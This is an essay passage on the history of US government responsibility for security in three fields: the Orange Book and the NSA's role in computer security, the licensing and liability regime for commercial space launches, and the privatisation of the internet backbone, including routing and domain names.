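The Air Force still wanted such machines. Its airlift command, for example, mostly moved ordinary cargo but occasionally flew secret missions with the same crews and aircraft, and it wanted to plan all its flights on one computer. A second panel, under the consultant James Anderson, found in 1972 that every team that had tried to break into an existing system had succeeded. It proposed an $8 million research programme built around a "security kernel", a small core of the operating system that would check every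 request for data. The core had to be small because engineers could not completely analyse a whole operating system.

Anderson's panel assumed that the government would finish the research and publish a specification, and that suppliers would then build to it. Steven Lipner points out in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that the panel paid surprisingly little attention to companies that designed computers for many customers. Lipner worked on the Air Force research and later managed a secure-computer project at the large computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The panel's plan suited a sole buyer, which the Air Force no longer was. Funding for its main project, a rebuilt version of the Multics operating system, collapsed in 1976, partly because some senior officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving.

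In the late 1970s, Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official, changed the strategy so that companies would build secure products for general sale and the government would grade them. Computer makers disliked this less than building to a government specification, but the strategy would work only if customers outside the government wanted security too.

Walker hoped to put the grading centre in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's secret communications, wanted control of computer security. When Walker described his plan to the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, in August 1980, Inman pounded his desk and said he would go to the President to stop it. The centre opened inside the NSA in 1981.

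### The Orange Book and its grades

The centre published its criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover, in August 1983. They defined seven grades. The main difference was between C systems, in which users decide who may see their files, and B systems, which attach a classification label to each file and enforce rules that users cannot override. In a B system, a user with a secret clearance cannot open a top-secret file even if its owner agrees.

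| Grade | Main requirement | Example from the 1982 drafting work |
|---|---|---|
| D | Little or no protection | Products nobody had evaluated |
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their files | Unix |
| C2 | Tighter access controls and a record of users' actions | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Classification labels and compulsory access rules | A modified Honeywell operating system |
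| B2 | A formal, documented model of the security rules | Multics, as the Air Force used it |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design follows the model | The Multics rebuild that lost its funding |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design follows the model | SCOMP, a secure Honeywell minicomputer |

Even at A1, the proof covered only the design, because the tools of the time could not prove a large program correct. The centre expected companies to start at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then move to the higher grades, where it thought the important work was.

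Vendors soon had trouble with the evaluations. The drafters had used IBM's mainframe security product RACF as an example of C2, but in 1984 it received only a C1, apparently because a new file could contain data left over from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought fixing this would slow the machine too much. Other arguments were about vague wording, such as whether a channel between two programs counted as a "named object" that needed access controls. An online forum for these questions collected more than 2,500 entries. The evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book asked for little documentation at those grades. Companies hired people to write these documents, which their own engineers did not use.

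The top grades took much longer. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military network, received its A1 in 1991 after five years of evaluation. DEC began planning an A1 system in 1981 and had a working prototype in 1984, but did not start full field tests until late 1989. By then the hardware was old, the system could not connect to the Ethernet networks customers used, and many customers were replacing shared machines with workstations. DEC also expected export controls to block sales even to NATO allies. Lipner cancelled the project in 1990 because he thought it would lose money. He has an interest in defending that decision, and MacKenzie and Pottinger report that some people on the project thought there were enough buyers. But Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP machines and never broke even on them.

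### "C2 by '92"

By 1990, Multics and SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems with a grade of B2 or higher. The government had already lowered its target to C2. In 1987 a committee of mostly defence and intelligence officials issued a policy that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, and the NSA's centre promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92".

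Evaluations did increase, according to Lipner's figures, from 24 in the eight years ending in 1991 to 52 in the next seven, with a peak of 17 in 1994. Some were of new versions of products that already had a grade. Of the 76 evaluations, 61 were at B1 or below.

The buyer-leverage calculation explains much of this pattern. The C2 requirements were close to what ordinary operating systems already did, so a firm could make the changes once, sell the same product to everyone, and keep its government customers. A product at B2 or above needed years of separate work that few customers outside government would pay for. Companies had no use for military classification labels. Banks cared about security, but they worried more about someone altering their records than reading them.

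Government departments did not buy many high-grade systems either. They would ask for strong security when inviting bids and then waive the requirement. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which long evaluations made secure products expensive and outdated, buyers chose newer and cheaper ones, and low sales pushed prices up further. The Pentagon's threat to buy elsewhere was weak because it kept buying the less secure products.

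But the requirements were also flawed. In a Navy experiment with secure email, the compulsory rules made the system almost unusable. A sole buyer might have persuaded firms to build more such systems without making them easier to use. By the late 1990s, researchers were finding security holes in graded commercial products as easily as in ungraded ones. In 2014 the American successor to the NSA centre stopped broad evaluations of operating systems because the benefit did not justify the cost. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book probably did more harm than good. The features it required at C2 are now common, but companies might have added them anyway.

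### The fight over civilian systems

While the NSA was grading products, it gained a larger role in protecting the government's own computers. In 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether that could really happen. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) takes the story from Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*.

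Reagan signed the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) on 17 September 1984. The directive made the director of the NSA the national manager for the security of government communications and computers, with authority to review and approve all security standards. It also covered unclassified government information whose loss could harm national security, so it applied to many civilian agencies. The government was only to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" private companies. The NSA had no power to make a private firm secure its computers, even when its role was at its widest.

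In 1985 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies and found every one vulnerable. The NSA had more expertise in securing such systems than any other agency, and its director, General William Odom, told Congress that giving the work to the Bureau of Standards would create two programmes when one was enough.

Critics objected mainly to secrecy and military control. Representative Jack Brooks said the NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that the agency had no public charter, so citizens would have no way to challenge its decisions.

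These fears grew in October 1986, when National Security Adviser John Poindexter signed the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). The policy's definition of sensitive information included economic, agricultural and industrial data. Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of the Bureau of Standards, told Congress that it covered any data worth spending money on. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a privacy campaign group's web page, describes the policy as extending the NSA's authority to computers outside the government. The policy's full title refers only to federal systems, but the House committee heard from database companies that feared restrictions on the public information they sold. Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the policy in March 1987 after negotiating with Congress.

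The *Computer Security Act of 1987*, which Reagan signed on 8 January 1988, made the Bureau of Standards responsible for security standards for sensitive but unclassified federal systems, while the NSA kept responsibility for classified and military systems. The Bureau had to use the NSA's technical guidelines only where it judged them suitable for unclassified systems. The Commerce Secretary could make the standards compulsory for federal agencies and could waive them. Each agency had to write security plans for its sensitive systems and train its staff.

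The NSA regained some influence in 1989 through an agreement with the Bureau, by then renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology. EPIC argues that the agreement undercut the Act. It also links the agreement's joint working group to the government's later attempt to promote its own encryption chip. In 1990 the White House replaced Reagan's directive with a narrower one for national security systems.

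### Who was left in charge of private computers

Congress gave no agency the job of making private computers secure. Under the Computer Security Act of 1987, the National Bureau of Standards could help companies that asked, but it could not inspect their products or order changes. The Act also explicitly gave no federal agency authority to control privately owned information. The computer-crime laws of 1984 and 1986 let prosecutors charge people who broke into certain computers, including those of banks, but did not require manufacturers to make their computers harder to break into.

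The government's declining share of purchases does not fully explain this. Congress can regulate a product that the government never buys, and it had put civilian reactors under a licensing agency even though private utilities ran them. In the 1980s Congress was mostly concerned with weak security in federal agencies and with keeping the military out of civilian information. Companies were asking for less federal control, and no computer failure had yet frightened the public as a reactor accident could.

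That left security to the firms that sold computers and the people who bought them. Software licences usually disclaimed responsibility for losses, so users generally paid for the damage caused by security flaws.

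## Space launch: from government rockets to licensed companies

A company needs a federal licence to launch a rocket from American soil, but not to sell a computer to an American customer. Both industries relied on military orders in their early years, but rockets can fall on people, and treaties of 1967 and 1972 make the United States liable for damage that its companies' rockets cause in other countries.

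### A monopoly without a law

Several American space rockets began as ballistic missiles, and companies built them. Martin Marietta made the Titan, General Dynamics the Atlas and McDonnell Douglas the Delta. From 1963 to 1982, manufacturers made such rockets only under contract to NASA or the Pentagon, according to *Origins of the Commercial Space Industry*, a history by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A firm that wanted to launch its communications satellite had to hire NASA, which bought a rocket and supervised the contractor that carried out the launch.

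NASA and the armed services bought every rocket and controlled the main launch sites, where they wrote the safety rules. No statute reserved launching for the government the way the 1946 Act had reserved reactors. In the late 1970s the government decided to replace most of its rockets with the Space Shuttle, and it stopped paying for their production in 1983. The Shuttle could not fly often enough for all its customers, and Europe's Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979, was competing for commercial satellites. Some American manufacturers began to think about selling launches themselves.

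### The Conestoga flight

Space Services Inc., a small Texas company, moved faster than the manufacturers. Its first rocket failed in 1981. On 9 September 1982 it launched another, Conestoga I, from Matagorda Island on the Texas coast. The rocket carried a dummy payload to an altitude of 189 miles and fell into the Gulf of Mexico ten and a half minutes after lift-off.

Commercial Space Report (1982), a newsletter with a correspondent at the site, pointed out that little of the hardware was new. NASA had supplied the motor, a stage of an old Minuteman missile, and the same contractors had already flown 18 identical rockets for NASA, the Air Force and other customers. Deke Slayton, a former astronaut who worked for the company, stood ready to destroy the rocket if it went off course. The company operated the rocket and had spent most of its $5 million on the launch, but the government had paid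 for much of the technology.

No agency was in charge of private launches. The FAA's only relevant rule dated from 1963 and kept hobbyists' and scientists' rockets away from aircraft, so the company needed an exemption. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave the company an experimental radio licence. The State Department treated the flight as an arms export, because rockets were on its list of controlled munitions and this one would land in international waters. NASA said it had no authority over private launches, but the other agencies asked it to check the rocket's safety because it had the experts.

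For its first attempt, the company had also sent its plans to more than 15 other federal agencies, including the tax service. Approval for the Conestoga took over six months and cost about $250,000. Several agencies could have stopped the flight, but none had a clear mandate to protect the people underneath it. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Background for 16 November 1983 Cabinet Council on Commerce and Trade Meeting* (1983) describes an indirect safety check, in which the State Department consulted other agencies about a rocket's hazards because a crash abroad could damage foreign relations.

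### Why the Transportation Department got the job

Members of Congress proposed different lead agencies for commercial launches. One House bill named the Commerce Department and a Senate bill named the FAA, while others suggested NASA or the State Department. In May 1983 President Reagan endorsed commercial launches and told a working group of officials to recommend a lead agency.

The group's first choice for lead agency was NASA, which knew the most about rockets. NASA asked not to be considered, because running the Shuttle could conflict with helping the Shuttle's competitors. It also objected to giving the lead agency access to other agencies' internal information, and said its bids for launch customers had to stay confidential. NASA was the government's main civilian launch operator, so its refusal does not fit the explanation that builders take charge of what they build.

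That left Commerce and Transportation, and the working group considered either suitable. Commerce argued that it was unlikely to overregulate because it was close to business and had no regulatory role in space. Transportation cited its experience of deregulating airlines and railways. It also oversaw the FAA, the Coast Guard and the office for hazardous materials, all of which would have some say over launches. Both departments mainly promised to help the industry grow. The intelligence staff thought Commerce had a slight edge, but Reagan chose Transportation in November 1983.

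*Executive Order 12465* (Reagan, 1984) made the choice official on 24 February. It made the Department of Transportation the lead agency for "encouraging and facilitating" commercial launches but left other agencies' powers intact. Congress gave the department the authority it lacked in the Commercial Space Launch Act of 30 October 1984. Nobody could launch without a licence from the department, but companies no longer needed separate launch approvals from other agencies, except for the FCC's radio licences and the Commerce Department's licences for satellites that photograph the Earth.

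The new system was soon faster. In 1985 Space Services asked to launch capsules of cremated human remains, and the department approved the idea in 40 days. Florida then blocked it because state law required a cemetery to have a road connection.

No disaster prompted Congress to pass the Act. Launch companies wanted a regulator because getting one licence was easier than dealing with many agencies, each of which might object. Computer makers needed no such approvals to sell their machines domestically, so they had no similar reason to ask for a regulator.

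The Act did little for the industry at first, because private rockets could not compete with the subsidised Shuttle. Then the Shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. That August, Reagan limited NASA's commercial launches to satellites that needed the Shuttle's special capabilities or raised foreign policy concerns. Most commercial satellites now needed another rocket, which gave private launch firms customers. A 1988 directive required federal agencies to buy launches from companies, and in August 1989 a Delta made the first licensed commercial flight to orbit. Congress had chosen the firms' regulator before the disaster, and the licensing office moved to the FAA in November 1995 as part of a departmental reorganisation.

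### How a launch gets its licence

Suppose a company wants to launch an Earth-photographing satellite on a new rocket. It must first consult the FAA about its plans, which can take months or even years, according to some companies. After the FAA accepts the application, it has 180 days to decide, though it can stop the clock while it waits for missing information. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) describes five reviews:

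| Review | What the FAA considers | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Danger to the public | The company analyses where debris could fall and how it would end a failing flight |
| Policy | National security, foreign policy and treaties | The Pentagon and State Department examine the plan |
| Payload | Dangers from what the rocket carries | The FAA leaves this to Commerce, which licenses the camera, and the FCC, which licenses the radio |
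| Financial responsibility | Whether the company can pay for likely damage | The FAA sets an amount and the company shows proof of insurance |
| Environment | Effects of the launch on its surroundings | The company may have to prepare an assessment |

The company also needs an agreement with air traffic controllers on closing airspace. The FAA is concerned with public safety and leaves the question of whether the rocket will deliver the satellite to the company and its customer. It can inspect sites, suspend a licence, or fine a company up to $100,000 for each day of a violation.

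The companies complain mainly about delay. In 2024 the head of their trade association told Congress that licensing cost millions of dollars per mission. FAA officials blamed the delays on incomplete applications and unfamiliar vehicles. By June 2025 the agency had issued eight licences under its new rules, Part 450, and had missed the 180-day limit on two of them. It approved Blue Origin's large New Glenn rocket in 114 days. These figures exclude the time companies spent in consultation before applying, so both sides could be right.

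### Three layers of liability

In 1988, Congress settled who pays for launch accidents. The launch company pays first, up to the "maximum probable loss". For third-party losses, federal regulations define this as the largest loss with at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. The law caps the required insurance at $500 million for third-party claims and $100 million for damage to government property.

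Suppose a launch has a one-in-500,000 chance of an accident that harms 10 people and a one-in-five-million chance of one that harms 50. At the $3 million per casualty that the FAA uses, the second accident would cost $150 million, so the company must insure for that amount. An industry committee has advised the FAA to raise the probability threshold to one in a million. The company would then need only $30 million of insurance, and the government's layer would begin at $30 million instead of $150 million.

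With inflation since 1989, that second layer can now reach roughly $4 billion. Anything beyond it falls on the launch company again, which may not have the money. The congressional auditors at the GAO found in 2012 that the average insurance requirement was about $99 million. With that rounded to $100 million, three imaginary accidents would divide as follows:

| Damage to outsiders | Company's insurance | Government | Above both layers |
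|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | none | none |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million | none |
| $6 billion | $100 million | $4 billion | $1.9 billion |

Launch companies have no shared pool like the one reactor owners have under Price-Anderson, so taxpayers cover the next layer of damage after a single company's insurance. Insurers told the GAO that they could generally cover $500 million per launch, which suggests the government could have shifted more of the risk to them. Launch companies feared that ending government coverage would raise their prices relative to those of foreign rivals. The government could not have fully escaped liability for damage abroad anyway, because the 1972 treaty does not cap what it owes other countries.

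### Passengers

FAA rules protect people on the ground much more than people on board a rocket. In 2004 Congress barred the agency from writing most passenger safety rules for eight years, so that the new industry could gain experience first. Congress has extended the ban several times, now until 1 January 2028. Companies must warn passengers of the risks in writing and state that the government has not certified the spacecraft as safe. The FAA can set requirements for crew, because their actions affect public safety.

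The Federal Aviation Administration can restrict a design or practice that has seriously injured or killed someone, or come close to doing so. The law therefore lets the agency act to protect passengers mainly after something has gone wrong. One pilot died on a 2014 test flight, but no tourist has died on a commercial mission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026).

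The FAA said in 2023 that it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. A RAND study that year also recommended letting the moratorium end. An industry committee disagreed in April 2025, finding no urgent need for a new framework while the industry was still at an early stage. But the industry has been slow to write voluntary standards, and after more than twenty years it still does not have a full set.

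### New activities in orbit

The FAA's authority covers launch and reentry, but not the time a vehicle spends in orbit. There, the FCC licenses radio use and requires satellites in low orbits to come down within five years of finishing their work, and the Commerce Department licenses private cameras that photograph the Earth. No agency has a general mandate for newer activities such as repairing satellites or manufacturing in orbit, although the 1967 treaty obliges governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization*, from the news site SpacePolicyOnline, reports that several Congresses and administrations have failed to agree on a system for doing so.

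In July 2026 the FCC approved a demonstration satellite from Reflect Orbital that will reflect sunlight to Earth (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Approves Reflect Orbital Demo Satellite to Test Redirecting Sunlight*). The FCC specializes in radio, but the obvious worries about this satellite concern light. The FAA was not going to settle them either, because it does not review payloads that the FCC regulates.

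### Why the government depends on SpaceX

NASA and the military influence launch companies both through the rules and as customers. NASA put safety requirements into its contract for SpaceX's Dragon capsule and certified the capsule before using it for regular astronaut missions to the space station. Private passengers on Dragon benefit from that safety work, even though the FAA could not have required it for their protection.

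*U.S. Space Dominance* (Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Transportation Department counted 329 commercial launches worldwide in 2025, of which 217 were American. In 2024, SpaceX made about five of every six American launches, including those for its own satellites. Launches of US government satellites brought in 22% of the industry's worldwide revenue that year, so the government was still a major customer.

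The government's share of SpaceX's revenue fell from 25.2% in 2023 to 24.2% in 2024 and 20.9% in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) puts total revenue for 2025 at $18.7 billion, so the government's share was about $3.9 billion. Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, brought in more revenue than any other part of the business.

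A customer that provides a fifth of a company's revenue can still ask for a lot, but it can't credibly threaten to leave unless it has another supplier. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the military's 12 medium and heavy national security missions and all five American cargo and crew missions to the space station, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The main American alternative for military launches, United Launch Alliance's Vulcan rocket, malfunctioned in February 2026 and was not due to fly again until November.

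A public quarrel in June 2025 tested how much the US government and SpaceX depended on each other. President Trump threatened the company's government contracts, and its head, Elon Musk, said it would start retiring Dragon, the spacecraft that carries NASA astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours. The White House then asked NASA and the Pentagon to list their SpaceX contracts but cancelled none, according to Space Odyssey Hub's *SpaceX Government Contracts Risk Analysis 2026*. Cancelling them would have hurt SpaceX, but NASA would have lost its regular American transport to the station.

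Fines put little pressure on a company as large as SpaceX. In 2024 the FAA proposed $633,009 in penalties for alleged licence violations on two SpaceX launches, an amount the company earned in revenue about every 18 minutes in 2025. Suspending its licence would hurt the company far more, but would also delay any government satellites whose launches needed that licence.

### The 2025 order and the push for more launches

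President Trump signed an order on commercial space on 13 August 2025, directing the Transportation Department to loosen its launch rules and the Commerce Department to propose a process for new activities in orbit. In July 2026 the FAA proposed to waive requirements of 13 environmental and natural resource laws for space licences, according to Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026). The agency proposed further changes to its Part 450 rules in the autumn. *FAA Proposes Flight Abort and Reentry Changes to Part 450 Space Rules* (Comoglio, 2026) describes three of them, on limits for aborting flights and on uncontrolled returns from orbit, and reports that the agency plans a wider overhaul in 2027.

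A national policy issued in August 2026 anticipated more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030, and the Transportation Department expects 10,000 by 2035. The safety standard allows an expected 0.0001 public casualties per operation. At that limit, 217 operations a year would cause one casualty about every 46 years on average, and 10,000 would cause one every year. Most operations should be safer than the limit, but a standard for each flight does not limit the total risk as the number of flights grows. The FAA also has a legal duty to promote the industry it regulates, a combination of roles that Congress ended for civilian nuclear power in 1974.

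The Office of Space Commerce (2026), part of the Commerce Department, proposed a voluntary certificate for activities in orbit. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Department of Commerce Proposes Space Commerce Certification Process*, officials would review a mission's safety and its effects on security and foreign policy, normally within 120 days and with a presumption of approval. Companies would still need any applicable FAA, FCC or imaging licences. In November 2026 the office chose four companies for a pilot.

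The certificate could give investors some assurance that the government will not object to a mission later. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that it could add to the uncertainty it aims to reduce. *Cleared for Launch*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, argues that Commerce appears to be avoiding the normal rulemaking procedure. The certificate is also a weak safeguard, because a company that expects a refusal does not have to apply.

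## The internet: a public network privatised without an owner for its security

In 1995 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, switched off the network at the internet's centre and left commercial networks to take its place. No agency became responsible for the security of the privatised internet. By contrast, Congress had chosen a regulator for private rockets in 1984, before any company had flown one to orbit.

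### Who paid for which network

People describe the internet both as a Pentagon invention and as the work of private companies, and each description fits a different period. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), started the ARPANET in 1969 to connect its contractors' computers, which came from different manufacturers. Few commercial networks existed then, as the historian Janet Abbate points out in *Government, Business, and the Making of the Internet*. Computer makers and telephone carriers later competed to sell their own networks, but none dominated the market.

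Few universities could join the ARPANET. In 1979 only 15 of the 120 US university computer science departments had a connection. The NSF paid for a separate network for computer scientists and then, in 1986, for NSFNET, which linked the NSF's supercomputer centres. NSFNET became the internet's main backbone, a high-capacity network to which smaller networks connect.

| Network | Who paid | Who built or ran it | Main users |
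|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET, 1969–1990 | The Pentagon | Contractors and defence agencies | Researchers with government contracts |
| NSFNET backbone, 1986–1995 | The NSF, with help from IBM, MCI and Michigan | From 1988, Merit, IBM and MCI | Universities and research laboratories |
| Commercial backbones, from about 1990 | Investors and customers | MCI, Sprint, UUNET and others | Companies, then the general public |

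Private firms were involved well before the handover. In 1987 the NSF hired a team of Merit (a consortium of Michigan universities), the computer maker IBM and the telephone company MCI to rebuild its overloaded backbone. *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* (2001), Kesan and Shah's legal study of the privatisation, reports that the team's $14 million bid was the cheapest of three serious ones, though not the best technically. IBM, MCI and the state of Michigan offered about $20 million more in equipment, staff and discounts. But public money paid for most of the early internet. The NSFNET programme cost the NSF over $200 million, and other public bodies probably spent more than $2 billion on networks that connected to it.

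### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 a worm written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began copying itself from computer to computer across the internet. It could enter through a debugging feature in a common mail program, or through an error in a program that told outsiders who was using a machine. It also guessed passwords and exploited computers that let in users of trusted machines without a login. It kept making new copies of itself, which slowed many computers until they were useless.

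GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) estimated that the worm infected up to 6,000 of more than 60,000 computers, or about one in ten. The worm apparently destroyed no data, but GAO warned that it could have with a few changes to the program.

According to the timeline in the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), programmers at Berkeley had fixed the mail flaw by about four o'clock the next morning. Distributing the fix was harder, because many sites had shut down their mail or disconnected from the network to protect themselves. One warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, which is in the same city. Most sites were clean within two days. At a review meeting the following week, participants said an "old boy network" of computer scientists, not government staff, had made the repair.

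Within weeks of the worm, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded an emergency centre called CERT at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CERT collected reports of security flaws, found experts who could fix them and told computer owners what to do. This gave the government much better information about the danger, but CERT could not order a software company to repair a flaw or a university to install the repair. In one break-in after the worm, GAO found that the vendor had not supplied a fix for a known flaw. In another, the site had received the fix but not installed it.

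The Pentagon had good reasons to act. It sponsored the ARPANET and Milnet, a separate network for unclassified military traffic, and the worm had hit both. Its laboratories and contractors had lost working time. It could also set up a centre by contract, without a new law from Congress.

Five federal agencies ran research networks on the internet, but none was in charge of the whole. A DARPA official told GAO's auditors that decentralised management had given the internet the flexibility to grow. GAO still wanted more than an emergency service, and recommended that the President's science adviser set up a group of agencies to make security policy for the entire internet.

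*Foundations of a Security Policy* (Oldehoeft, 1992), a study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed a policy for the planned national research network that gave duties to users, network operators and software vendors. Its foreword acknowledged that existing research networks offered no assurance of security and had no written policy on which to base such assurance. No organisation with authority over the network endorsed the draft.

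### Handing the backbone to companies

The NSF allowed its backbone to carry only traffic that supported research and education. The legal database Lexis could use it to serve law students, for example, but not lawyers at Apple. In 1988 the government let MCI connect its commercial email service for "experimental use", on the grounds that researchers could then write to more people. Other email companies soon got the same permission.

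NSF officials understood that the rule would encourage companies to build their own networks. In 1991 three commercial providers agreed to link theirs so their customers could reach one another without crossing the government's backbone. The regional networks that connected universities to NSFNET also wanted business customers. Karen Frazer's *NSFNET*, the project's final report, quotes a Merit manager who wondered whether Michigan would have to build a second internet for Ford. In October 1992 Congress relaxed the rule, allowing other traffic if it made the network more useful for research and education.

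In 1990 the contractors Merit, IBM and MCI created a non-profit company, Advanced Network and Services, to run the backbone. The company also sold commercial connections over the same lines that served the NSF. Rivals called this unfair competition, and a House subcommittee held hearings in March 1992. The NSF's inspector general later found several problems with how the agency had managed the arrangement.

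*Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020), an online history, argues that the NSF set the terms of privatisation because Congress moved too slowly to keep up with the network. Abbate's *Privatizing the Internet* (2010) describes the agency as caught between scientists who wanted an academic network, politicians who wanted a broader public one, and companies that wanted to sell services. When the NSF published a draft plan in June 1992, industry sent more than 240 pages of comments, mostly about the danger that a few firms would win all the work.

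The final plan was the National Science Foundation (NSF)'s *Network Access Point Manager, Routing Arbiter, Regional Network Providers* (1993). The NSF would pay for exchange points where commercial networks could connect, a small high-speed backbone for research, and an organisation to keep records of the routes between networks. It would also subsidise the regional networks' connections for up to four years. The whole plan would cost about $18 million a year.

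The National Science Foundation asked for security standards in only one part of the plan. Firms applying to manage an exchange point had to propose security standards for it, and the agency ranked these fourth among six specific criteria for choosing a winner. A company that wanted to connect its network there had to meet conditions on speed, technical protocols and fees, but none on security.

White House reports in 1987 and 1989 had called for a secure research network, and in 1991 an NSF official described security as a concern "growing bigger every day". Kesan and Shah conclude that the government still never seriously dealt with security while NSFNET existed. They attribute this to a lack of lobbying for security, whereas publishers and software firms had persuaded Congress to require copyright protection on the new network. This can only be part of the explanation, because the clause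 they quote from the 1991 law also covered network security in general, and agencies did little about copyright protection either.

The NSF switched off its backbone on 30 April 1995. By then the number of connected networks had grown from 217 in July 1988 to 50,766, of which 28,470 were American. Stephen Wolff, who ran the NSF's networking division, saw no reason to keep paying for something that companies now sold as an ordinary product. That was sensible for a research agency, which has to stop funding old projects to start new ones. But the shutdown also left no public body able to set conditions for the network at the centre of the internet.

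The ARPANET had closed in 1990, so the Pentagon no longer sponsored a general research backbone. CERT continued, but only as an adviser. The Computer Security Act of 1987 covered federal systems and did not apply to the new commercial backbones. The FCC had exempted services of this kind from the rules for telephone companies in 1980, and it did not regulate the backbone firms.

The government could, however, act when the private backbones threatened competition, because an agency already had a law to enforce. When the telephone company WorldCom bought MCI in 1998, the Justice Department made MCI sell its internet business first. According to Kesan and Shah, the merged firm would otherwise have owned 70% of the internet.

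### How false routes spread

With no central map of the internet, each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and they pass this information on to their own neighbours. Networks do this with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which engineers from IBM and Cisco sketched on a napkin. NSFNET was the first network to use BGP in regular service, according to *NSFNET*. Basic BGP gives a router no way to check that a network has a right to the addresses it announces.

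Suppose a bank's network announces a block of 1,024 addresses, and another network, by mistake or on purpose, announces 256 of the same addresses. Routers follow the announcement for the smaller block, because it normally gives a more precise direction. Wherever the false announcement spreads, traffic for those 256 addresses goes to the wrong network. That network can discard the traffic, which cuts off the bank's customers, or copy it and send it on, which the bank may not notice. Encryption can stop the other network from reading the messages but not from discarding them.

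If the false announcement covered all 1,024 addresses, it would compete with the bank's own. Each router would choose between them based on its operator's business preferences and the number of networks along each path, so some customers would reach the bank and others would not.

A network operator can protect others by checking its customers' announcements against a record of who holds which addresses and rejecting any that do not match. Under the NSFNET contract, the Merit team ran both the backbone and its routing system. The 1993 plan gave routing records to a separate organisation so that no backbone company would control information its rivals needed. Networks at the exchange points had to help keep the database current, but the National Science Foundation did not require them to use it.

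Address holders can now publish digitally signed records, which are much harder to forge. These records help only when other networks check them. Even then, a dishonest network can name the rightful holder as the final destination and falsely present itself as a stop on the way.

Operators have a weak incentive to check because most of the benefit goes to others. Imagine ten networks of equal size. Checking costs a network $1 million a year and prevents $3 million in losses, spread evenly across all ten:

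| Networks that check | Losses each network avoids | Net gain for a network that checks | Net gain for a network that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.3 million | –$0.7 million | $0.3 million |
| 5 | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 10 | $3 million | $2 million | no such network |

All ten networks are better off if everyone checks than if nobody does. But any one of them saves $1 million by stopping and loses only $0.3 million in protection. A network would check without outside pressure only if it would otherwise suffer more than a third of the losses its checks prevent.

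Real networks differ in size, and a very large one may suffer enough of the damage to justify the expense. Large operators can also refuse to connect with careless ones. By 2001 a few firms had about 80% of the American backbone market, so an agreement among them could have changed normal practice without regulation. Sherman (2020) found that BGP and the domain name system were still vulnerable 25 years after the handover. He thought many firms were not making full use of their influence over internet security, and urged policymakers to give them better incentives.

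### Domain names and the root file

The domain name system had a central point that officials could hand over. It translates names that people can remember into the numerical addresses that routers use. To find www.example.com, a computer called a resolver first asks a root server where to find the records for ".com". The ".com" servers direct it to the servers for "example.com", which supply the address. (Resolvers remember recent answers, so they can usually skip some of these steps.)

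The root servers all rely on one small file that lists the top-level domains, such as ".com" and ".org". Whoever controls the file can add or remove a top-level domain for the whole internet, which is why Froomkin (2000) writes that control of the root gives "singular power in cyberspace". The US government held that control because it had paid for the system and hired the contractors that ran it.

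Network Solutions, a contractor, had a government-granted monopoly on registering domain names. It sold for $3.9 million in 1995 and later reached a market value of $21 billion, a rise Kesan and Shah attribute to excessive fees. In 1998 the Commerce Department published a policy for privatising the domain name system, and a new non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), took over its management. The government kept a supervisory role.

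The US government also planned to give up its stewardship of the internet's domain name system. Kehl (2015) told a House committee that this would be the logical end of the process that had begun in 1998. The committee worried about the stakes, but Kehl argued that the DOTCOM Act, a bill on the transition then before Congress, was unnecessary and could make it harder for the government to protect American interests. US stewardship ended in 2016.

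Public money funded both the naming system and the early routing system, but only naming got a permanent manager, ICANN. The most likely reason is that somebody has to decide what goes into the root file, while routing works without central decisions. ICANN is still not a full risk owner, because it is a private body and cannot force network operators to adopt a safer protocol. Kesan and Shah also criticised its early decisions as closed to the public.

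### Whether an owner would have helped

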